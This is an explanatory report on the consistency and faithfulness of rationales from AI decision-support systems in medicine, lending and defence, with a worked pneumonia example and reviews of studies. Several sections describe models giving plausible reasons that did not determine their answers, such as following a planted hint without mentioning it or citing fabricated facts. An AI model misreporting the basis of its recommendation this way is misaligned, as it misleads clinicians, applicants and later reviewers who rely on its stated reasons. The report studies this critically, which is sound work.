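# Why the reasons and evidence behind an AI recommendation must be consistent in clinical, financial and defence decision support

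## What are a rationale and its supporting evidence, and what should they be consistent with?

An AI decision-support system is a program that examines a case and proposes what a person should do about it. Hospitals use such systems to suggest diagnoses and treatments, lenders use them to assess credit applications, and armed forces use them to sift intelligence and nominate targets. Older systems often returned only a score or a label. Many newer systems run on large language models, which generate text, and by default they also give reasons and facts from the case that appear to support those reasons.

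Most research has focused on whether the AI's answer is right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that studies in medicine have largely neglected how a model's explanation affects the physician who reads it. Some argue that the reasons and selected facts affect trust, audit and later action as much as the answer does. Testing that argument takes preparation because a stated reason can be flawed in several different ways.

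In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with pneumonia. She is alert, takes 24 breaths a minute, and has a blood pressure of 118/70 and a blood urea of 9.1 mmol/l. The hospital's system gives the recommendation "Admit to a ward" and states that the pneumonia is of moderate severity, with a CURB-65 score of 2, because of her age and raised urea. These stated reasons are the rationale. Her age and urea result are the supporting evidence, which the system picked out of a record that may hold hundreds of facts.

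CURB-65 is a severity score for pneumonia. According to *Improving Discrimination in Predicting Level of Care Needed for Patients*, it gives one point each for confusion, a urea above 7 mmol/l, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure (below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) and an age of 65 or over. *CURB-65 for community-acquired pneumonia severity using severity index* classes a score of 0 or 1 as low risk, 2 as moderate and 3 to 5 as high. If this hospital admits patients who score 2 or more, the output is consistent, and anyone with the chart can check it in a minute.

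### Four relations that can fail separately

A rationale should agree with the recommendation it accompanies, with the record of the case, with whatever determined the system's output, and with the rationales the system gives when someone runs the same case again.

Disagreement between the reasons and the recommendation is the easiest to spot. Suppose the line still reads "Admit", but the text below it reads "She is alert, her blood pressure is normal, and treatment at home is appropriate." The first two statements are true, but the reasons support sending her home, and a reader can see the conflict without opening the chart. Real systems also give answers that conflict with their reasoning. *CLExEval* (2026), a framework for grading clinical reasoning in language models, counts the wrong answers in which the right diagnosis had already appeared in the model's reasoning. HuatuoGPT, a medical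 model, did this in 44 of 100 failures.

The text could also support admission but misstate the patient's data. For example, it could give her respiratory rate as 32 when her chart shows 24, which would add a point and make her high risk. The recommendation would still be correct, because her two genuine points were enough, so a check of recommendations alone would miss the error. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems, gives a similar example in which a model must score a 58-year-old man with atrial fibrillation on eight clinical rules. One reasoning trace applies all eight correctly. Another makes four systematic errors, which involve confusing variables, skipping rules and taking evidence from the wrong places, but reaches the same correct score.

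A rationale can also misrepresent the record without containing a false statement. Perhaps the woman has chronic kidney disease and her urea has stood near 9 for years. The cited result is accurate, but the system left out the history, which would change how a doctor read the result. This is why Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, want graders to score completeness separately from correctness.

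It is harder to check whether a rationale is consistent with what determined the output. Suppose the rationale has its original text, which cites moderate severity, a score of 2, age and urea. It supports admission and every word matches the chart. But the triage nurse had typed "probably for admission" in the notes. The system recommends discharge if that phrase is deleted, but still recommends admission if the phrase stays and the urea is changed to a normal value. The nurse's remark determined the recommendation, and the rationale omits it. Reading alone would not reveal this; someone has to alter the input and run the system again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 medical exam questions, each with an added line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. Three commercial models from 2025 chose the wrong option between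 74% and 85% of the time, and two of them almost never mentioned the hint.

Finally, someone runs the unaltered record a second time. The system again returns "Admit", but now because the patient's oxygen level is low and she lives alone, both of which are in the chart. The two runs have perfect answer consistency, the rate at which repeated runs give the same recommendation, but no rationale consistency, the extent to which they give the same reasons and cite the same evidence. Bolla and Deb Purkayastha (2026) found a similar pattern across different models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, where pairs of models could agree on answers while sharing only 8.8% of the clinical concepts they cited.

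This last kind of disagreement may not always be a fault, since two good doctors might also pick different reasons for admitting the woman. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that many tests of explanations assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, shifting reasons for one unchanged case are a sign that the stated reasons are not the ones the model used. But language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so two runs might reach "Admit" through different reasoning. Shifting reasons are therefore grounds for suspicion, but not proof that the stated reasons are false. Steady reasons prove little either, since a system could print the same false respiratory rate on every run. Shifting reasons cause a clearer problem in practice, because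 one ward team would watch the woman's urea and another her oxygen, depending on which run they read.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale represents what determined the system's output. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on distinguishing the two. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) distinguish both from explanation correctness, which is whether the statements in a rationale are true of the case and the subject matter. In their study of chest X-rays, three radiologists rated correctness on a scale from 1 to 7.

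A rationale for the pneumonia patient could be faithful, plausible or true without being either of the others. Suppose her temperature is 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, which is normal, but the system mistakes the figure for Celsius. It recommends admission and states that 98.6 °C shows a dangerous fever. This rationale is faithful to what moved the output, but it is false and no clinician would believe it. Now suppose the nurse's remark sways the system, but it cites new confusion and a respiratory rate of 32. This rationale is plausible because it reads like a textbook description of severe pneumonia, but neither finding is in the chart and neither influenced the output. If the same remark sways the system but it cites her 2019 knee replacement and her use of a statin, the rationale is true, but it neither persuades anyone nor explains the recommendation.

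In practice, the awkward case is a rationale that is plausible and correct but not faithful. Some developers produce such rationales deliberately. *EarlyDx* (2026), a test set of emergency diagnoses, includes optional rationales that tie each diagnosis to a specific finding at admission, such as a lab value or a vital sign. A language model wrote them after seeing the confirmed diagnoses, so *EarlyDx* describes them as post-hoc explanations of known labels. They may still help a reader check the diagnosis against the evidence, but they do not record how anyone or anything reached it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, similarly argues that when a model predicts a human choice correctly and then explains it persuasively, neither success shows that the explanation reflects the source of the choice.

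Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with those highlights than without them, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and want researchers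 to measure degrees of it, which later work has tried to do in several competing ways. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) criticises language-model research for continuing to favour plausibility.

An explanation can cite accurate facts and still mislead, because their accuracy makes a wrong conclusion more credible. Kayser and colleagues distinguish four situations by the correctness of the advice and of its explanation. Good explanations are "convincing" when the advice is right and "misleading" when it is wrong. Poor explanations are "confusing" when the advice is right and "revealing" when it is wrong, because they help a clinician notice the error.

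### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that a system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, following it or overriding it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that either can occur without the other. A junior doctor on a night shift may distrust the admission system but follow it because there is nobody else to ask. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Rewording a rationale might raise trust without changing what users do, so researchers cannot substitute a questionnaire for a count of users' decisions.

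Few medical studies allow a comparison of clinicians' attitudes with their actions. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 experiments and deployments. Of these, 20 measured attitudes, 18 measured actions and 33 measured performance, but only five measured all three. In finance, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that people who knew a financial scenario well were more willing to rely on the advice, while familiarity was less strongly linked to trust. However, the study measured what people said they intended to do rather than what they did.

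Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the concept to aviation research. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that it produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the AI Act uses the term and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers remain aware of the tendency.

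### Where a rationale goes

The reasons given for the recommendation "Admit" stay in the woman's chart after she is admitted, so an error in them can harm later decisions even though it did no harm to the decision to admit her. Suppose the emergency doctor accepts the output that contains the false respiratory rate and pastes the text into the admission note. The next morning, a ward doctor reads 32, counts 24, and concludes that she is improving quickly, when nothing has changed. She may go home too early as a result. If she then dies, a reviewer who finds "high risk" in the note may ask why the emergency team sent her to an ordinary ward.

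The text a language model writes may also become evidence for another program. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) built a system for emergency departments at two academic medical centres. A language model first writes a summary of how ill the patient is, and a second stage uses that summary as evidence to predict whether the patient will come back and need admission.

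In each sector, some people read the rationale when the decision is being made and others read it afterwards. In a hospital, the clinician reads it first, and a coroner may read it after a death. A loan officer reads the reasons for refusing an application, and a bank examiner, who inspects lenders on behalf of a regulator, may later read the file. The applicant also reads the reasons and wants recourse, which is a change the applicant can make that would reverse the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) holds that a refused applicant should get the true reason for the refusal and clear guidance on what to improve before reapplying. In a military headquarters, a staff officer preparing a strike for a commander's approval reads why a building is on the target list, and an investigator may read the same explanation after the strike.

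The coroner, the examiner and the investigator review a recommendation after the decision has been made, when they can no longer follow or override it. They want to know why the event happened, so the faithfulness of the rationale matters more to them than it did to the first user. It is also hard for them to test that faithfulness, because by then the operator may have replaced the model or lost the exact input.

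### The claim in a form that evidence could refute

This report examines the claim that changing the rationale or the cited facts, while the recommendation stays the same, changes what people believe, conclude or do about as much as changing the recommendation would.

Y(r, e) denotes a measured response, such as the share of doctors who admit the patient, when they see recommendation r with reasons and evidence e. Changing only the reasons changes the response by Y(r, e′) − Y(r, e), and changing only the recommendation changes it by Y(r′, e) − Y(r, e). The claim is that these two differences are comparable in size. "Comparable" is imprecise, but a reasons effect half as large as the recommendation effect would probably satisfy most people who hold the view, while one a tenth as large would refute it.

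The response has to be specified each time, because a reader's belief, conclusion and action can differ, and later readers can respond differently from the first. For example, a false respiratory rate might leave every admission decision unchanged but still lead a coroner to the wrong finding.

The recommendation itself can have a large effect on what the first user does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. A rationale would have to change users' decisions by tens of percentage points to have as large an effect.

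The comparison is difficult to run because changing a recommendation but not its reasons can make the two contradict each other. "High-risk pneumonia" under "Send home" looks like a malfunction, and people may react to the mismatch instead of the changed advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, though they used everyday moral dilemmas instead of medical cases. They wrote replies in which either of two values could justify either of two decisions. For example, care for one's family can justify refusing a promotion, to be with the children, or taking it, to support them. They used a questionnaire to establish what each of 121 participants valued. Each participant then saw eight dilemmas with three AI advisers: one matched both the decision their values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched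 only the reasons.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, with 40% of selections. By the measure above, this does not clearly show that reasons mattered more to them than decisions. The reported gaps imply that about 31% chose the adviser that matched on both and about 29% the one that matched on the decision alone, so when the adviser agreed with their decision, sharing their reasons raised its share by roughly two points. When the adviser shared their reasons, recommending the opposite decision raised its share by 8.3 points. When participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, preferences shifted back towards the adviser that matched on both, and the share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting one act on their behalf.

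Participants chose among advisers on questions without a right answer, and nobody had to act on the advice. They also never saw a reply that differed from their own view in both decision and reasons, so the study cannot show whether the effect of the reasons depends on the decision they come with. A clinical version would need to pair each decision, "Admit" and "Send home", with two sets of reasons that could support it, and record what each doctor then did with the patient.

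## How often do AI systems give the same recommendation for different stated reasons?

To count how often a system gives the same recommendation for different reasons, researchers need to score how much two sets of reasons overlap and specify what changes between runs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses "repeatability" for agreement under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement when a specified condition changes, such as the user or the set-up.

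A common score is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both sets together:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Suppose three runs all recommend admission, but the first cites facts A, B and C, the second cites A, D and E, and the third cites C, F and G. The first and second runs share one of the five distinct facts they cite between them, so their overlap is 0.2. The overlap between the first and third is also 0.2, and between the second and third it is 0. The mean overlap is 0.13, although answer consistency is 100%. The score drops quickly as the lists diverge. For example, two runs that each cite five facts and have three in common score only 0.43.

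### Six models on medical exam questions

Bolla and Deb Purkayastha measured the answers and reasons that six language models gave over repeated runs. The models answered 150 questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a model had to write out its reasoning, list three to five key clinical concepts, choose one of five answers and state its confidence. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and zero is the least random setting.

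Their Explanation Stability Index measures how similar the reasoning text is from run to run:

ESI = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of runs and eᵢ is an embedding of the reasoning in run i, meaning a list of numbers that represents the text's content. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar content, and ten runs give 45 pairs to average. Their Causal Faithfulness Score tests whether the cited concepts affect the answer:

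CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

C is the set of concepts the model cites, A(q) is its answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) is its answer after the researchers delete concept c from the question. If a model cites five concepts and its answer changes after two of the five deletions, it scores 0.4.

The models mostly repeated their answers, with consistency ranging from 73% for OpenBioLLM-8B to 96% for MedGemma-27B, both medical models. The concepts they listed varied far more, with a mean Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.03 to 0.14 between runs of the same model. Two five-item lists with one item in common score 0.11, so even the model with the highest overlap repeated little more than one concept between runs. These averages include pairs of runs that gave different answers, but most pairs gave the same answer in the four of six models with answer consistency above 90%.

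Different models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. In the most extreme case, MiniMax-M2.5 and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers but shared 9.3% of concepts.

Only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when Bolla and Deb Purkayastha removed them. The faithfulness score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398), and it fell as answer consistency rose (rank correlation −0.466). They infer that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. They also warn that a model that always gives the same answer may be using the same shortcut each time instead of reasoning consistently.

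The study appeared in September 2026, and the models it tested were small or dated by then. Three had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the only commercial one, GPT-4o-mini, came out in 2024. Some figures also differ between the study's tables. The six faithfulness scores average 0.25, not the reported 0.233, and the stability index for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. These discrepancies are minor, but the study's inferences have more serious problems.

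### Facts that support an answer independently

Suppose the pneumonia system does follow CURB-65. The woman's age and urea give her the two points she needs for admission. Deleting either fact changes the recommendation, so a rationale that cites both has a faithfulness score of 1. Now suppose she is also confused, which gives her three points. The system uses and cites all three facts, but deleting any one of them still leaves two points, so the recommendation stays at "Admit" and the faithfulness score is 0.

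In general, if a system needs k facts to reach a conclusion and the patient has more than k such facts, deleting any one of them will not change the answer. The score then measures how close the case is to the threshold and is lowest where the evidence is strongest. This could explain why correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones, and why MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, since a question that most models answer correctly may well contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

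Deleting all the cited facts together would help to separate the two explanations. If the woman's age, urea and confusion were deleted, a system that follows CURB-65 would send her home, while one that had copied the nurse's remark "probably for admission" would still admit her. The test is imperfect because facts the model used but did not cite could also keep the answer unchanged. Bolla and Deb Purkayastha acknowledge that redundant cues can survive a deletion, and propose deleting several concepts at once in future work. Until someone does so, a low score could reflect either a shortcut or abundant evidence.

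### Answers that change by chance

A deletion counts as having an effect if the new answer differs from the original. But at a temperature of 0.7, the answer may differ even with nothing deleted. Bolla and Deb Purkayastha give the temperature for the ten repeated runs but not for the deletion test, and they report no baseline in which a model answers the unaltered question again.

Suppose a model gives its usual answer with probability p and one alternative the rest of the time. Two runs on the same unaltered question then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.08 when p is 0.96 and 0.39 when p is 0.73. Less consistent models would therefore get higher faithfulness scores even if deletions had no effect on their answers, which is the same negative link between consistency and faithfulness that the study found. The table compares each model's score with this chance rate, assuming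 that the deletion test also ran at 0.7 and that all questions were equally stable.

| Model | Answer consistency | Faithfulness score | Disagreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

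Chance could account for the whole score for GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, but probably not for the other three. The estimate is rough because a third possible answer would raise the chance rate, while a mix of very stable and very unstable questions would lower it.

The study's worked example suggests that this is a real problem. GPT-4o-mini answered a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and the study classed three of the five concepts the model cited as causal. Two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, do not appear in the printed case description. Deleting them would leave the description unchanged, so unless the deletion also altered the answer options, the answer must have changed for another reason. The model also changed its answer on one of three paraphrases of the question, which suggests that its answer was already unstable.

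Setting the temperature to zero would not fully solve the problem. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a test of trading strategies written by language models, notes that outputs can still vary because of rounding in the computation and because some models route text through different internal components. Researchers who control the hardware can reduce this variation. In *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents, a model on a local server set up for deterministic output returned identical replies to identical prompts in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. Without such control, researchers can rerun the unaltered question as often as the altered one and subtract the disagreement that rerunning alone produces.

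### Different words for the same reason

Free-text labels are also hard to compare. One run might list "cardiac anomalies" for the newborn and another "overriding great vessel". A program that compares the labels word for word would count two findings where a clinician would see one. Bolla and Deb Purkayastha do not describe a step that merges equivalent labels.

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much synonyms affect measured overlap. Patel used GPT-5.4 to turn 750 diagnostic explanations into graphs of findings and diagnoses. When GPT-5.4 processed the same explanation twice, the labels overlapped by only 0.43, although the reasoning was identical. The score was low partly because it averaged three overlaps and counted any category that was empty in both graphs as zero. Dividing the 8.8% overlap between Bolla and Deb Purkayastha's models by 0.43 gives about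 20%. This correction is crude because the two studies produced their labels differently, but it suggests that synonyms explain only part of the disagreement.

Patel's five models were also much stronger, and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He tested whether a model reasons similarly about clinically similar patients, and found that its explanations for them overlapped barely more than its explanations for dissimilar patients. Matching synonyms by meaning did not change that result. He also reports that two models' graphs were about as similar when both models got a diagnosis right as when both got it wrong (0.488 against 0.484). This comparison is weak evidence about shared reasons, because the shape of the graphs accounts for about 89% of the similarity score and clinical content for almost none of it.

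Comparing whole texts instead of labels can hide disagreement. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, their reasoning was still 96% as similar as it was between runs with the same answer. In one pair, both explanations listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer but reached opposite conclusions. GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed with its answer. High text similarity, such as the 0.66 to 0.89 that Bolla and Deb Purkayastha report, is therefore weak evidence that reasons are stable. Low label overlap is also weak evidence of instability.

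### Clinical tools and psychiatric risk scores

The recommendation itself often changes when a tool is given the same case again. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools on four hospital cases, running each case five times on each tool. The cases involved decisions on which doctors also disagree, such as whether to transfuse a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin has fallen just below the usual threshold. In 12 of the 24 combinations of tool and case, at least one of the five runs gave a different recommendation, and in the least consistent combinations two of the five did.

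Results from other clinical studies range from frequent change to none. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of tools for planning cancer treatment, cites one study in which 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries about 362 breast cancer patients. In another study it cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancers. The studies used different patients and models, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from the model.

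Irrelevant details can also alter the stated reasons. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the pronouns in medical cases and compared the model's explanations. Most remained very similar, but some of the least similar pairs cited different symptoms as decisive.

*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. The researchers asked four models to score the risk that a psychiatric patient would need hospital care and to state how much each feature of the patient contributed to the score. Each of the 50 synthetic patients had 15 relevant features, and the researchers added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, in batches of five. With four prompts and five repeats, this made 44,000 runs.

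The models often gave these non-clinical facts about as much weight as clinical ones, with a medical-sounding justification. In one response, a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk as a "potential barrier to accessing care or maintaining independence". In another, being bilingual subtracted 0.5. The size and even the direction of such weights varied between patients. Panda and colleagues describe these patterns from reading the responses. They did not measure how often the patterns occurred or check whether the stated weights matched what affected the score.

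Their figures on the scores have the same weakness as the deletion test. The scores shifted most after the first five irrelevant facts, which they take as a sign that models are most sensitive to the first noise added. But they measured the absolute difference from each patient's baseline score, which is zero at the baseline by definition and would rise above zero on any fresh set of runs, even if the added facts had no effect. The further growth in that difference as more facts were added is better evidence that the facts mattered. That growth was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini under all four prompts, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash under only one.

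Some evidence suggests that reasons and answers usually vary together. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) graded ten models on hospital cases and found a correlation of 0.85 between diagnosis and reasoning scores across 3,033 case-model pairs. To score well, the reasoning had to cite the relevant patient data and match that of an expert panel. The correlation is evidence against models routinely giving irrelevant reasons for correct diagnoses. It does not rule out variation between runs, because each pair received one grade and two different explanations could both score well. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, a study of HIV treatment questions, both the answers and the explanations agreed more within a family of models than between families.

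### Repeated runs in finance

Few financial studies compare written reasons across repeated runs, but several record the evidence a system uses or the factors behind its score. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can call software tools, on invented compliance and data-quality cases. On the data-quality task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools on only 26%. In at least 58% of cases, therefore, it reached the same decision through different sequences of tools. Some of these sequences differed only in order. The set of tools was the same in all three runs on 56% of cases, so in at least 28% the agent reached the same decision using different sets of tools.

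One of these cases was a trade record with a negative price. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but the agent also called the tool for escalating a problem to a human in the first run only. The agreement may be partly artificial, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the agent's output. On the compliance task, by contrast, another model followed the same steps in every run of three cases but reached different decisions.

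The number of runs also affects these figures. Khatchadourian calculates that a system which gives one answer 90% of the time will give the same answer across three runs in 73% of cases, but across eight runs in only 43%. A consistency rate from a three-run study therefore cannot be compared directly with one from an eight-run study.

Credit scoring allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can hold the prediction fixed and rerun only the explanation. Many lenders pair their models with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a score. SHAP replaces some of the applicant's data with values from a sample of other people and records how the score changes, so a new sample can change how the inputs rank. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an applicant whom a model refuses. One run of SHAP attributes the refusal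 mainly to the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The next attributes it mainly to her savings, checking account and credit history, so the two explanations have no main factor in common.

How often this happens depends on the data. With one neural network on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On the smaller dataset that Alice's example comes from, the usual top factor ranked first about 96% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also summarised the comparison sample, which made the rankings much more consistent but not more accurate, since they often differed from those obtained with the full data.

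Retraining the model adds further variation, and some of it is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when two inputs carry the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. Their example is income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Two equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders, so any single ranking will be wrong about one of the models unless it declares a tie. Across 20 retrainings, SHAP can put income first about half the time. The cause is redundancy between the inputs, which also undermines the deletion test. When any of several facts could support the same recommendation, there may be no unique reason to report.

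When a language model writes financial advice more than once, the recommendation may change along with the text. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) had a model write advice for simulated individuals, then used a second query to convert the advice into numbers. Over five repeats, most of the variation in the numbers came from writing the advice anew rather than from converting it.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

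Checking whether an AI system answers consistently helps to find errors but can miss many of them. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, including items from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, for example by reordering the options, and scored how well the answers agreed. Answers with low consistency were wrong 34% of the time, against 6% for those with high consistency. But about 90% of answers were highly consistent, so that group contained 60% of the errors. In more than three-quarters of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so asking again would not have exposed them.

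Bolla and Deb Purkayastha's results fit this pattern, since their most consistent model was also the most accurate and their least consistent was the least accurate. Their warning about consistency applies to the reasons, not the answers.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a criterion, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it did. Models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for exam accuracy. The link held only between models; a single model did not make the most mistakes on the topics where it was most consistent. With only ten models, something else could be responsible, such as a general tendency to approve any text. Much of the effect came from one test, in which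 a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then evaluates that reason. A model that approves its own incomplete reasons may also omit safety warnings from its medical advice, a common mistake in the set.

Agreement between different models has similar limits. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same report of relevant evidence for each of 169 radiology questions. The average share of models with the correct answer rose from 74% to 81%. More models agreed on the correct answer for 95 questions, but more agreed on a wrong answer for 11. On those 11 questions, a doctor who consulted several models would have found stronger support for a mistake.

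AI systems can also support a consistent recommendation with false statements. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, a study of treatment decisions for heart patients, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 gave the same recommendation for the same patient in all ten runs, but every model tested produced fabricated or inconsistent statements.

### When different reasons are harmless

Differences in stated reasons don't harm a decision when every reason is true and each set of reasons is sufficient. For example, the confused pneumonia patient has three CURB-65 points, for age, urea and confusion, and any two of them justify admission. One run could therefore cite age and urea, another age and confusion, and a third urea and confusion. Any two of these runs have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33, but none of them contains a mistake.

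When two AI systems' reasons rest on incompatible facts, at least one of those facts must be false. In one of Landon and colleagues' cases, a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen from 1.6 to 1.85. According to Grok 3, this did not meet the criteria for acute kidney injury, while Gemini 2.0 Flash treated it as a likely injury. Landon and colleagues found that Gemini had misapplied the definition. Gemini recommended against discharge in all five runs, so its consistency did not reveal the error. Comparing the two tools' reasons would have shown that something was wrong, even to someone who did not know the correct definition.

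True reasons can also be a problem if they call for different next steps. Four of the six tools usually recommended a transfusion for the heart-failure patient. Grok cited the risk of fluid overload and advised giving the blood slowly, with a diuretic. OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors, did not list that risk among its main considerations and simply advised transfusing now. A study that counted only recommendations would record these two as agreeing, but the patient's treatment would differ.

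## Do clinicians respond to the explanation or to the recommendation?

In the United States, the reasons that software gives a clinician help determine whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, and so are not meant to rely primarily on the recommendations. In guidance on the exemption revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, asks developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data they built it on and how they validated it, and to show the clinician relevant information about the patient.

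The exemption makes sense only if clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation are more likely to notice when it is wrong. The most detailed experiments on this use X-rays and other scans. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption and counts as a device whatever reasons it gives, but the results still show what clinicians do with an explanation.

### Telling review apart from persuasion

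Suppose clinicians answer yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right with probability p. They follow its right advice at rate a and its wrong advice at rate b. They are correct when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, so

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If explanations help clinicians review the advice, the gap widens between how often they follow right advice (a) and how often they follow wrong advice (b). If explanations only make the advice more persuasive, a and b rise together. When both rise by d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d, where p is how often the system is right, so accuracy improves whenever the system is right more than half the time. For example, if the system is right 75% of the time and clinicians follow both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, accuracy rises by five points. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that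 clinicians are reviewing the advice, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice is more informative.

### Chest X-rays with text and heat maps

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 images. For each image the system named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the reader decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

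Each participant read 20 images with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map of the regions that influenced the system, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced all the advice.

The researchers split the radiologists' correctness ratings at the median to sort the cases into the revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing situations described earlier. In their revealing example, the system wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped readers notice the mistake. In the confusing example, it correctly identified aspiration, which is inhaled food or fluid, but explained it so badly that readers did worse than with no explanation.

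The misleading example was a false finding of bleeding in the lung. The radiologists rated its explanations highly, and these led readers to agree with the system. An explanation can be rated highly and still mislead if, for instance, it describes the position and size of a shadow accurately and is wrong only about its cause. The convincing example was a correct diagnosis of pneumonia with good explanations, and readers were very accurate, especially when the explanation was text.

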